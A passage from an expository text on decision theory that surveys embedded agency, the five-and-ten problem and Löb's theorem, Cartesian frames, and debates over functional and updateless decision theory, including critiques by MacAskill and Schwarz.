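Schwarz proposes adding new elements to the agent's probability function, one for each inner state that can control its behaviour. In the robot, these states are motor commands. The element X* labels a command without describing it or anything else in the world. The robot learns from experience how likely it is to move left given X*, and can lower that probability from 0.8 to 0.5 if the floor turns out to be more slippery than expected. When it chooses X*, it becomes certain of X* but not that it will move. He thinks human decisions should be modelled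 the same way. The marksman can then have as many options as he needs without having to describe any of them.

A label can exist even if the agent can't use it. Suppose a demon will strike her down as soon as she is about to decide to turn left. She still has the label for turning left, but she can't make that decision. Schwarz sets such cases aside by limiting decision theory to agents with full control over their decisions.

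By Herrmann's standards, this proposal loses part of what Jeffrey gained. The labels are not ways the world might be, so the agent's choice is again separate from the propositions that describe nature. Schwarz accepts this and concludes that Jeffrey was not quite right to represent choices as ordinary propositions. The list of options is also given in advance again, though now by how the agent is built rather than by whoever poses the problem.

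## What goes wrong when a program can work out its own choice in advance?

Schwarz's robot has labels for its motor commands, which keep its choices separate from the facts it has beliefs about. A program that can read its own source code has no such separation. If it is deterministic, its code and inputs settle what it will do, so it could in principle calculate its own choice as it would any other fact. This can lead it to choose badly even when the decision is trivial.

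### Agents outside and inside their worlds

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare two agents, Alexei and Emmy, in *Embedded Agency*. Alexei plays a video game. He affects the game only through the controller and sees it only on the screen, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pictures and look for the presses that give the best result. He can model the whole game, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. Her choice is a fact about that world, and only one of her possible acts will happen, so it is unclear what she is comparing when she picks the best one.

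Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic. Their formal example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner, which considers every computable environment and chooses the acts with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not computable, so it cannot be part of any environment it considers. Emmy is an embedded agent. She has no clear boundary where inputs arrive and outputs leave, she is smaller than her world and made of the same kinds of parts as the rest of it, and she can reason about herself.

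Savage's table suits Alexei because someone has already separated the rows from the columns, whereas Emmy is part of the world she is choosing in and has to work out the rows herself.

### Dividing by zero

Suppose a program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and is designed only to maximize the money it gets. It should take the $10, but it is surprisingly hard to write a program that has access to its own code and reliably makes that choice. This is called the five-and-ten problem.

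Suppose first that the program follows EDT and is certain that it will take the $10. To evaluate the other act, it needs the probability of getting $5 given that it takes the $5:

P(gets $5 | takes $5) = P(gets $5 and takes $5) / P(takes $5) = 0/0

The value of taking the $5 is therefore undefined, and the program cannot compare its two options. In this case it will take the $10 anyway. But a program that was certain it would take the $5 could not calculate the value of taking the $10, so it could not discover its mistake.

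The standard theory makes it hard for a program to avoid being certain of its own choice. A Bayesian agent gives probability 1 to every logical truth, including what a known program does with a known input.

### Taking the $5 because of a proof

A program could use proofs instead of probabilities. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that works like this:

1. Search for a long time for a proof of a statement of the form "if the program takes the $5 it gets x, and if it takes the $10 it gets y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
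2. If the search finds such a proof with x greater than y, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

The program's payoff is whichever bill it takes. If its search for proofs is long enough, the program always takes the $5, although one would expect it to find no proof that the $5 is better and so take the $10.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. It applies to formal systems strong enough to make statements about what they can prove. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P", it can also prove P. An article in the online review Inference explains why this is surprising. If the system's axioms are sound, meaning that everything they prove is true, then "if P is provable, then P" is true for every statement P. Yet the system can prove this only for statements it can already prove.

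Now let P be the statement "if the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". The "if" here is the one Bonanno used for Bob's shower, which makes a conditional true whenever its first part is false. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that P has a proof.
2. The program will find a proof that the $5 is better, and will take the $5.
3. It will get $5, so the first half of P is true.
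4. It will not take the $10, so the second half of P is also true, because its first part is false.
5. So if P has a proof, P is true.
6. The formal system can go through steps 1 to 5 itself, since they rely only on the code of the program and of the world. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P.
7. The program finds the proof and takes the $5.

P is true, although it looks false. Because the program does not take the $10, "if it takes the $10, it gets $0" is true, and so is "if it takes the $10, it gets $1 million". The mistake was to compare acts using this kind of "if". Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. The program rejects the $10 because of a statement that is true only because the program rejects the $10. Thinking longer does not help, because the proof contains no error for the program to find.

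They admit that this program is slightly rigged, since a proof can only ever lead it to take the $5. A fairer program would look for any proof about the two payoffs and take whichever bill had the higher payoff in that proof. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the world's code makes it very easy to prove that each bill pays its face value. But if someone rewrites the world's code to do the same thing in a more complicated way, the proofs of the face values become longer while the spurious proofs hardly change. The program may then find a spurious proof first.

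*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows exactly when this happens for one class of programs. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which evaluates a whole policy by what follows if the program adopts it.) These programs go through the possible payoffs of each act in a fixed order, record the first one they can prove, and then take the act with the highest recorded payoff. They use a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given statement has a proof.

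The spurious argument works only if such a program has access to its own search order, because it has to infer that it will find the proof of "if it takes the $10 it gets $0" before any proof of a different payoff. If it could infer this without the order, it could prove in the same way that it takes the $10, and the formal system would contradict itself. When it has the order, its choice depends only on the true payoffs and the payoff it tests first for each act. Suppose it first tests whether the $5 leads to $5 and whether the $10 leads to $0. It can then prove that it will not take the $10, so it records $0 for the $10 and takes the $5. If it instead tests a payoff of $10 first for both bills, it takes the $10.

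### Acting against any proof of one's own choice

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) sets out a repair that Vladimir Nesov suggested. Before the program looks for payoffs, it checks whether it can prove that it will not take some act. If it can, it takes that act at once. Researchers call this "playing chicken with the universe".

If the formal system is sound, the program will never carry out the threat. A proof that the program will not take the $10 would make it take the $10, so the system would have proved something false, which a sound system cannot do. The system therefore cannot reach conclusions about the $10 by first proving that the program will not take it.

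Slepnev applies the rule to a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor runs the program to see what it will choose. The code for the boxes is enough to prove that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000 and two-boxing to $1,000, whatever the program's own code is. If the system could also prove that one-boxing leads to $42, the two results together would prove that the program does not take one box, and the program would respond by taking one box. So a sound system has no such proof, and the program compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box.

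Benson-Tilsen proves that, for the programs he considers, only one kind of search order guarantees the best result if it has to be fixed without knowing the true payoffs. For every act, the program must first test the highest possible payoff (or an imaginary infinite one). This amounts to playing chicken. If the program ever proved that it would not take an act, it would record the top payoff for that act and so have the strongest possible reason to take it.

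However, the repair requires a halting oracle, which no real computer has. A real program could limit the length of the proofs it considers, but Slepnev finds this unsatisfying because nothing in the decision problem determines what the limit should be. The rule is also safe only if the axioms are sound. If a mistake in them let the program prove that it would not drive off a bridge, the rule would make it do so.

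Benson-Tilsen also worries that the program seems to be undermining its own self-knowledge, and that it is unclear whether a program that could edit its own code would keep the rule. A third worry is that the rule doesn't extend easily to probabilities. The obvious version is to take any act that has probability 0, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical statements, this may only raise the act's probability to an infinitely small value.

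A gentler fix is to withhold the program's source code from the prover, so that it cannot predict the program. A commenter on the forum post *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* says this seems to bring back a Cartesian barrier, with the decision process on one side and everything else on the other. The objection is fair, because the program gets the right answer by becoming more like Alexei, and it may no longer be able to recognize when something else in its world depends on the same code.

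### Leaving some doubt

A computer's hardware might always fail, so perhaps a program should always give some probability to each of its acts, but Demski and Garrabrant doubt that this is enough. If the program is 95% confident that it faces the five-and-ten problem, the spurious proof can still work within that 95%. Giving an act a small probability also makes its value defined, but not necessarily sensible.

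Suppose an agent nearly always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The left path is worth 5, and the right path is worth 10 to a working agent but −100 to a damaged one. Given that the agent goes right, it is almost certainly damaged, so evidential decision theory (EDT) gives going right a value close to −100. A working agent that follows EDT therefore goes left every time and never learns that the right path is better for it.

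People also have strange expectations about acts they don't expect to choose. Someone who is sure he will take the $10 may think, "I'd have to be blind to take the $5." This thought is harmless because it discourages an act he has good reason to avoid. But a program can form equally strange expectations about the act it ought to choose.

A program can correct false beliefs about what its acts would lead to by taking each act now and then at random, which researchers call epsilon-exploration. If it takes the $5 in 1% of its choices and the $10 in the rest, it earns $9.95 on average instead of $10, and it learns from experience what both bills are worth. Exploring does more harm when the bad act is dangerous. The program must also be unable to predict when it will explore, since otherwise it could treat exploring as a special case that shows nothing about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant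 suggest having the program take a different act whenever it is too sure of what it will do, which is much like playing chicken with probabilities.

Even then, an agent can learn the wrong lesson from exploration if others respond to what it normally does. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an explorer who wants a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character and will not hire anyone disposed to steal. The interviewer might not foresee a theft that comes from random exploration, or might consider it too unusual to punish, so the explorer could learn that stealing benefits her. If she then starts to steal as a normal practice, nobody will hire her.

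Newcomb's problem has the same difficulty. In the discussion below his post, Slepnev objects that replacing acts at random works as intended only if all the copies of the program use correlated random numbers. Suppose the program normally takes both boxes but takes one box in a random 1% of cases, and the predictor runs a copy of it. If the copy draws its own random numbers, it takes one box in 1% of cases whatever the original does, so the program learns that one-boxing earns $10,000 on average and two-boxing $11,000. If the copy shares the original's random numbers, the predictor can foresee the program's exploration, and the program learns that one-boxing always earns $1,000,000 and two-boxing always earns $1,000.

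### Limited reasoning

The argument about the $5 bill assumes that the program has time to find the proof. Real programs have limited memory and speed, but these limits alone do not remove the problem, because Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources. He also uses this kind of self-reference to show that programs that can prove things about themselves and one another can achieve mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and do better than they would in Nash or correlated equilibrium. A program that could not reason about itself in this way might lose such benefits.

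Benson-Tilsen hopes instead for a theory of logical uncertainty, which would let a program have credences about calculations it has not finished. The program could then assign a positive probability to taking each bill, and calculate a value for each choice, before it works out what it will do. Herrmann's agents are in this position until they finish deliberating.

This removes the division by zero but doesn't guarantee that the program's expectations are reasonable. Suppose a program predicts its acts and their results from past experience, and starts out expecting $0 if it takes the $10. It takes the $5, gets $5 as it expected, and becomes more confident that it will take the $5 next time. Nothing it experiences contradicts its belief about the $10. It needs to explore to find out that it is wrong, so learned self-prediction has the drawbacks of exploration as well.

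### Telling an agent what it will do

A program that plays chicken does the opposite of whatever its own proofs predict. The same trick works against an outside predictor. Demski and Garrabrant point out that no predictor can correctly tell an agent what she will do if she does the opposite of whatever she hears. Logicians call this kind of reasoning a diagonal argument.

With two possible acts, there are four ways to respond to an announcement:

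| Response | Told "$5" | Told "$10" | Correct announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the $5 | takes $5 | takes $5 | "$5" |
| Always take the $10 | takes $10 | takes $10 | "$10" |
| Do as predicted | takes $5 | takes $10 | either |
| Do the opposite | takes $10 | takes $5 | none |

A predictor's announcement is correct if the agent responds to it by doing what it describes. If she always does the opposite of what he announces, no announcement can be correct, however well he understands her. This gives some support to Gilboa's conclusion that a theory of choice should not assume that the agent knows the choice she is making.

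Despite this argument, the predictor can still predict her act correctly by keeping the prediction from her. He can work out that she will take the $10 if he says "$5". He can then write "$10", seal it in an envelope and say "$5" to her. The written prediction will be correct, although the announced one is wrong. He can also tell the correct prediction to anyone who will not pass it on to her.

An agent who doesn't deliberately defy forecasts can be told a correct one. If she does whatever is predicted, the predictor can decide which bill she takes by choosing what to tell her. Demski and Garrabrant note that he has this power only because of how she responds, and that her responses are up to her. If she always took the $10, his forecast would not affect her choice.

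Announcing a probability can also help. Suppose an agent who hears that she will take the $5 with probability p takes it with probability 1 − p. The announcement "0.5" is then correct. More generally, if her probability of taking the $5 changes continuously with the announced one, at least one announcement is correct. An agent can make every announcement wrong only if this probability changes discontinuously, as it does for the agent who does the opposite of what is announced.

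### What an agent can control and observe

Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, builds the diagonal argument into a general account of what agents can do and know. A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of possible environments, and a rule that assigns a possible world to each option-environment pair. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in a paper also called *Cartesian Frames*, describe the frame as a generalized decision matrix. It has rows and columns like Savage's table, but it has no probabilities, and its entries need not be things the agent values.

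In one of Garrabrant's examples, an agent knows the weather before deciding whether to carry an umbrella, so her options are policies:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Never carry | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry only in rain | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry only in sun | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

A fact, such as "she has an umbrella", is a set of possible worlds. Garrabrant defines three relations between an agent and a fact S:

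- She can *ensure* S if S is true in every world of some row.
- She can *control* S if she can ensure it and can also prevent it, meaning that S is false in every world of some row.
- She can *observe* S if, for any two rows a and b, there is a row that gives the same world as a wherever S turns out true and the same world as b wherever S turns out false.

In the table, she controls whether she has an umbrella, because "always carry" ensures it and "never carry" prevents it. She can also observe whether it rains. Observing a fact, in this sense, means being free to make one's choice depend on it in any way one likes. She has this freedom because, for any two rows, some row matches the first in rain and the second in sun. If the table had only its top two rows, she would still control the umbrella but could no longer observe the rain, because no row would have her carry an umbrella only when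 it rained.

Garrabrant's theorem is that if a frame has at least one column, no fact is both controllable and observable. To prove it, suppose some fact S is both, and pick any column. Since the agent can both prevent and ensure S, some row a makes S false in that column and some row b makes it true. Since she can also observe S, some row c copies a if S is true and b if S is false. If c makes S true in this column, it gives the same world as a, in which S is false. If c makes S false, it gives the same world as b, in which S is true. Both cases are contradictions. Row c would be the policy "make S false if it is true, and true if it is false", which nobody can carry out.

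The theorem requires at least one column because in a frame with none, every requirement holds trivially, and an agent with at least one option controls and observes everything. The theorem has no other exceptions, but it permits some odd cases. An agent with a single option controls nothing but can observe every fact, because the only policy she could want to copy is the one she has. Garrabrant also adds a third column to the umbrella table, in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. She then controls nothing, since no row can prevent the meteor world or turn it into another. She still counts as observing the meteor, even though she does not exist in the world where it strikes.

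A related theorem is stronger. An agent with at least one option can both ensure and observe a fact only if it is true in every world in the table, and so was bound to happen anyway.

### From observing to believing

The proof also shows that an observable fact must be true throughout a column or false throughout it. The environment alone therefore determines any fact that an agent can freely make her choice depend on, which is what decision theorists wanted from states. But the environment can also determine facts that the agent cannot observe, such as the weather when the umbrella table has only two rows.

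If an agent can control whether she takes the $5, she cannot choose a policy that responds freely to whether she will take it. She can respond freely to an announcement, since the announcement is a column. But she cannot observe whether the announcement is correct, because she controls that too. In the table of four responses, she can ensure that it is correct by doing as predicted, or prevent this by doing the opposite.

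She may still have a credence in her own act. A diner can be 90% confident that she will order red wine without being able to follow the policy "order white if I am going to order red". Frames contain no probabilities, and observing a fact requires much more than having an opinion about it. So the theorem does not support Spohn's and Levi's claim that deliberating agents have no credences about their own acts. It is closer to Levi's weaker claim that an agent who is certain of her choice has nothing left to choose, because an agent can observe her own act only if she does not control it.

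The theorem also does not determine which facts belong in the columns. Garrabrant and colleagues use Newcomb's problem, with one column where the opaque box contains money and one where it does not. In that frame, the agent does not control whether the box is full. But if the predictor is never wrong, two of the four worlds never occur, and someone could instead draw a frame with a single column, in which one-boxing leads to a full box, two-boxing leads to an empty one, and the agent therefore controls the contents. The theorem holds in both frames, so it cannot show which is right. It implies only that if the agent does control the contents, she is not free to look into the box and choose accordingly, because she could then take both boxes whenever it was full.

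A frame also assumes that the agent could choose any of the rows. Someone who has worked out what the five-and-ten program will do could describe it with a single row, and its choice would then be observable but not under its control. A designer choosing which program to write will include a row for each bill. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, she can do this because she stands outside the problem and has already done most of the work of setting it up, by dividing the world into an agent and a hole where the agent goes. An embedded program has to find such a division from inside the problem. Cartesian frames let it describe the possible divisions but give it no rule for picking one.

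## Does an agent control a predictor's model of it?

Cartesian frames do not settle whether the agent in Newcomb's problem controls what is in the opaque box. Functional decision theory (FDT) offers a way to decide. On this theory, an agent's choice is the output of her decision procedure, and whatever else computes that procedure varies with her choice. If the predictor made the forecast by computing this procedure, the forecast varies too, so she should not treat it as a fixed state.

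*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates this with two calculators on opposite sides of the world that both work out 6288 + 1048 and show 7336. Neither causes the other's result, but it would be odd to imagine the sum coming to something else and only one display changing. Both displays depend on the same piece of arithmetic. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. It includes causal dependence, as when a scribe copies down what a calculator in Paris shows, but not coincidence. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink if the one in Paris had been green.

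*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020, *The Journal of Philosophy*) defends the same theory and adds new counterexamples to EDT and CDT, including one in which the best act is causally dominated.

### Setting the output of a procedure

In the version of CDT that uses Pearl's causal graphs, an agent evaluates an act by intervening on it. She sets the variable for her act, recalculates everything the act causes, and leaves the rest alone. FDT applies the same operation to a different variable:

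1. The agent's graph includes a variable for the output of her own decision procedure, given her beliefs and what she has observed. Arrows run from it to her act and to anything else that computes the procedure.
2. For each option, she sets this variable to that option.
3. She recalculates everything that depends on the variable and holds everything else fixed.
4. She chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

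She can have a variable for the output before knowing what it is, just as someone can write "the sum of 6288 and 1048" before working it out.

In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the output to both the act and the forecast. If the agent sets the output to "one box", she takes one box and the probability that the predictor filled the opaque box is 0.99, so her expected payoff is $990,000. If she sets it to "both boxes", that probability falls to 0.01 and her expected payoff is $11,000. She holds fixed the predictor's accuracy and the rules for filling the box, but not the box's contents. In effect, she assigns a credence of 0.98 to the column "full only if she takes one box", while CDT assigns it zero.

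An FDT agent who knows all this is nearly certain that she will take one box, and so 99% confident that the box is full. Under FDT she should still take only that box, because to evaluate taking both, she has to suppose that her procedure returned "both boxes", and on that supposition the box is probably empty. The two-boxer's dominance argument changes the act while holding the forecast fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares think every way of imagining alternatives has its own version of dominance, so the argument only restates CDT's way of imagining them.

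FDT gives the same scores as EDT here, but the two treat correlations differently when they do not come from a shared procedure. In the smoking case, a gene causes both smoking and cancer without modelling anyone's reasoning, so an FDT agent holds her genes fixed and smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a CDT agent who could bind herself in advance would also treat the two cases differently. She would commit to one-boxing before the predictor made the forecast, but would see no point in committing not to smoke.

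FDT also avoids the instability of Death in Damascus. With the earlier payoffs, if Death is never wrong, staying scores 0 and going to Aleppo scores −1, so an FDT agent stays. She would also pay up to 4.5 for the merchant's coin toss, which a CDT agent always refuses.

It may still seem wrong to say that an agent controls a mathematical function, or what a predictor did yesterday. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT has a similar difficulty if determinism is true, because a deterministic agent can do only one thing, yet CDT requires her to imagine doing others. They conclude that any objection in principle to saying that she controls her procedure's output also applies to saying that she controls her own act.

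This comparison only partly works. Even if the past and the laws determined that Suzie would raise her hand, it is logically possible for her to have lowered it, given a different past or different laws, whereas it is not logically possible for a function to return a different output for the same input. The cases also differ on Schwarz's account of ability, on which Suzie can do something if an available decision would bring it about. Her decision can bring it about that she lowers her hand, but not that the predictor built a different model of her yesterday.

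### Choosing a policy before looking

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2009, evaluates policies instead of acts. A policy π assigns an act to every observation the agent might make, and its score is

V(π) = P(O₁ | π) × u(O₁, π(O₁)) + … + P(Oₙ | π) × u(Oₙ, π(Oₙ))

Here O₁ to Oₙ are the possible observations, π(O₁) is the act that the policy assigns to O₁, and u(O₁, π(O₁)) is the expected utility of observing O₁ and then doing that act. The probabilities are the agent's priors, held before she observes anything. She finds the policy with the highest score and does the act it assigns to her actual observation.

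In most decisions this makes no difference. If her policy does not affect which observations she makes, and her response to one observation does not affect what happens after another, she can maximize each term separately. The best policy is then to do whatever is best given each observation, such as taking an umbrella when she sees rain.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) overlooks this in one of his objections. He imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but who has now tasted both and prefers hummus. If she ranked her choices by her prior, he says, she would order avocado. Demski answers in the comments that the best policy according to her prior is to order whichever she turns out to prefer, so she would order hummus.

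Evaluating policies and evaluating acts give different recommendations in Transparent Newcomb, Gary Drescher's version of the problem, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. Suppose again that the prediction is right 99% of the time, and that the agent sees the million.

CDT and EDT first update on what she sees. The large box is certainly full, so taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000. Both theories recommend taking both. UDT compares four policies:

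| Policy | If the box is full | If the box is empty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box if full, both if empty | 0.99 × $1,000,000 | 0.01 × $1,000 | $990,010 |
| One box either way | 0.99 × $1,000,000 | 0.01 × $0 | $990,000 |
| Both boxes either way | 0.01 × $1,001,000 | 0.99 × $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Both if full, one if empty | 0.01 × $1,001,000 | 0.99 × $0 | $10,010 |

The first policy is best, so a UDT agent who sees the million leaves the $1,000 behind. She believes the million is there, but her response to a full box affects how likely she was to see one, so in evaluating that response she must also consider the cases in which the box is empty.

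FDT reaches the same result by choosing one response at a time. An agent who sees a full box keeps her probabilities unchanged and sets the variable for what her procedure returns when the box is full. If q is her credence that her procedure returns "both" when the box is empty, one-boxing scores 990,000 + 10q and two-boxing scores 10,010 + 990q, so one-boxing scores far higher whatever q is. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses whole policies, but they think the difference matters only when several agents are involved.

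The recommended act depends on which of the agent's responses the predictor forecasts. Suppose the predictor puts the million in the large box if it forecasts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it *empty*. The best policy is then to take both boxes if the large one is full and only the large one if it is empty. An agent with this policy gets nothing if the large box is empty, and its expected payoff is 0.99 × 1,001,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,990.

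Yudkowsky and Soares defend one-boxing by comparing it with a case from Derek Parfit. A driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy finds a hitchhiker dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. If survival is worth $1,000,000, paying after a safe arrival corresponds to leaving the $1,000 box after seeing the million in the other. Many people think the hitchhiker should pay but would themselves take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that intuitions about such cases are unreliable. But the judgments may differ partly because the hitchhiker owes the driver something.

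### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

If an agent's procedure returns "one box", she has to suppose something mathematically false to evaluate two-boxing. The five-and-ten program went wrong when it reasoned from such a supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares supply the dependencies by hand, as arrows in a graph, and say that finding a way to derive them is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, raises three difficulties in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). First, mathematicians reason from false suppositions in order to derive contradictions. If everything that follows mathematically from the false supposition that the procedure returns "both boxes" would be true, then the large box would be empty and would also contain a million. Second, an agent who supposes a mathematical falsehood while remaining certain of basic arithmetic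 has incoherent probabilities, because arithmetic implies that the supposition is false. Third, the supposition concerns everyone who ever uses the procedure, and it is unclear what else to hold fixed, such as what the procedure returns in other problems.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians can reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is presumably contradictory. This shows that people can reason about a mathematical claim without knowing whether it is true, but not what an agent should suppose about her own procedure once she has worked out what it returns.

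In his comments on MacAskill's critique, Demski agrees that the difficulty is serious and says it would seem damning if another theory could avoid it, but he argues that none can. EDT has the same difficulty when an agent can prove what it will do, as the five-and-ten problem shows. He thinks CDT has it too, because physics is mathematical and so physical alternatives are ultimately mathematical ones. The argument about CDT is less convincing, because a causal decision theorist can imagine a world with different initial conditions and the same mathematics. Demski himself does not expect people to accept it readily.

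Schwarz wonders why the agent doesn't just suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes both boxes. This supposition is consistent, since such agents exist. It would work for a predictor who studied her, because the predictor would have made a different forecast if she had been a different kind of agent. But it would not connect her with a distant twin who independently came to reason as she does, since the twin would have been the same even if the agent had been different. FDT's defenders want the theory to cover both cases.

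Another suggestion is that these suppositions depend on what the agent knows. In *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game*, two players each choose A or B, and both get 10 if both choose A and nothing otherwise. The second player learns either that she will choose the same as the first or that the first will definitely choose A. Both statements are true, and she should choose A on hearing either one. But she treats the first player's choice as varying with hers if she learns that their choices will match, and as fixed if she learns that the first player will choose A, even though the first player is the same in both cases.

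This explains how an agent can treat a fixed fact as variable in her reasoning. But it makes one-boxing in Transparent Newcomb harder to defend, because the agent can see that the box is full, just as the second player can hear that the first will choose A. Under UDT, she should reason as if she did not yet know this, so a defender of UDT must give some further reason for disregarding what she knows.

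### When does a predictor compute the procedure?

MacAskill objects that most predictors would not need to compute an agent's procedure. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, a predictor could do better than chance by knowing where someone is from. FDT would treat this as a mere correlation and recommend two-boxing. According to MacAskill, this removes much of the theory's motivation, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

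Demski is content for FDT agents to take both boxes against some weak predictors. He also thinks a prediction can depend partly on the agent's choice. Suppose 10% of Scots read a fairy tale in childhood that influences how they choose. When a Scot who read it imagines choosing differently, she should perhaps imagine the other readers choosing differently too, which would slightly change what a predictor expects of Scots. But FDT's advice then depends on details that nobody yet knows how to work out.

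MacAskill's second objection concerns borderline cases. A physical process might both incline people to take one box and cause money to appear in it, in which case FDT recommends two-boxing. We can gradually alter the process until it becomes a full model of the agent. At some point a tiny change would have to switch the recommendation to one-boxing, which he finds implausible.

Demski replies that every theory of expected utility has switching points, since a small change can always reverse the ranking of two close options. This reply works if the agent is only uncertain about the process. Let r be her credence that the forecast depends on her procedure, and suppose the forecast is 99% accurate either way. One-boxing is better by $979,000 if the forecast depends on her procedure and worse by $1,000 if it doesn't, so she should take one box if r is above about 0.001. The two options have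 equal expected payoffs at that value, so her expected payoff doesn't jump when she switches.

However, r needs to be a credence in something, and MacAskill denies that there is always a fact about which procedure a physical system computes. He describes a foreign calculator that is just like ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It computes the same thing as ours if the sign means "positive" there and something different if it means "negative", but nothing in the machines themselves determines which description is right.

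The example is weaker than it seems, because FDT requires only dependence, not identical procedures. If 6288 + 1048 came to something else, the foreign display would change too, however we read the minus sign. MacAskill has a more serious example. On many accounts of computation, a physical system computes a great many functions at once, depending on how its states are matched to symbols. Some part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's procedure, and under FDT she would then have to imagine the economy changing with her choice. Demski agrees that a satisfactory account must rule this out and that nobody has one. He adds that people who think consciousness depends on computation also need facts about which computations are taking place. Their need is a reason to look for such an account, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

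### Acts known to be worse

Even with these details settled, FDT would recommend acts that the agent knows will leave her worse off. Schwarz gives the example of someone who could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. FDT can recommend that she refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to receive such demands. Schwarz calls this insane, since she has already received the demand and can't choose to avoid it.

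FDT's advice depends on how reliable the blackmailer is. Suppose that ruin costs $1,000,000 and that the blackmailer always targets people who would pay but occasionally targets someone who would refuse. In a similar case from Yudkowsky and Soares, where the demand is for $1,000, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer targets less than 0.1% of those who would refuse. For a demand of $1, the rate must be below one in a million. Below that rate, an FDT agent refuses to pay the $1 and is ruined, even when she knows that the blackmailer has targeted her by mistake.

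In a harsher example from MacAskill, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note saying it had predicted she would take Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn from her choice.

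FDT recommends Left. A policy of taking Right costs $100 every time, while a policy of taking Left costs no money and leads to burning to death in only one case in 10²⁴. Left therefore scores higher unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. MacAskill objects that an agent who is certain what each of her acts would bring about should choose the one with the best result.

Another commenter on his critique points out that the story does not specify what the simulated agent sees. If she sees no bomb, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb. The predictor then nearly always leaves Left empty, and if it makes a rare error, the agent pays $100 and lives. UDT recommends burning to death only if the simulated agent also sees a bomb.

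For that version, Demski compares the agent to a gambler who loses a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour. Losing does not show that he was wrong to bet. But the gambler chose before he knew the result, while the agent has not yet chosen and can still pay $100. The comparison shows that taking Left is a good policy to adopt in advance, but not that she should carry it out if she never committed to it and can see the bomb.

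In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* (EDC, chs. 7 and 8), Schwarz discusses a general principle behind such objections, that an agent should not choose an act if she knows some identifiable alternative would leave her better off. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a similar one for sequences of choices, and that CDT violates the second principle. If he is right, CDT's defenders cannot simply appeal to the first principle against FDT.

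FDT's defenders also say that its followers end up better off. Schwarz answers that this depends on the comparison. Among people who have already received the blackmailer's demand, those who pay do better. Over a lifetime, those known to refuse may do better, because they receive fewer demands. But a CDT agent proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in might also do better over a lifetime.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem. They admit they have no precise definition of fairness. Such a definition would have to exclude cases like one in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), where a government tortures everyone who believes in FDT. A commenter replies that one can invent such a case against any theory.

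Schwarz's case of procreation is harder to dismiss. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them, and he has a worse life than a CDT agent in his place. Yudkowsky and Soares could object that the comparison should give the CDT agent a father who followed CDT. That father would have had no children, so the CDT agent would not exist. This answers the charge that FDT agents do worse than CDT agents, but it doesn't give the son any reason to make himself miserable now.

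MacAskill proposes to keep what is attractive about FDT by evaluating acts and dispositions separately. By CDT's standards, it can be right both to defect against one's twin and to be the kind of person who cooperates. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) describes the debate as an impasse and proposes to treat FDT and similar theories as theories of commitment. On either proposal, FDT and CDT no longer compete directly, because FDT concerns what to be committed to and CDT concerns what to do.

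### Placing a procedure in a problem

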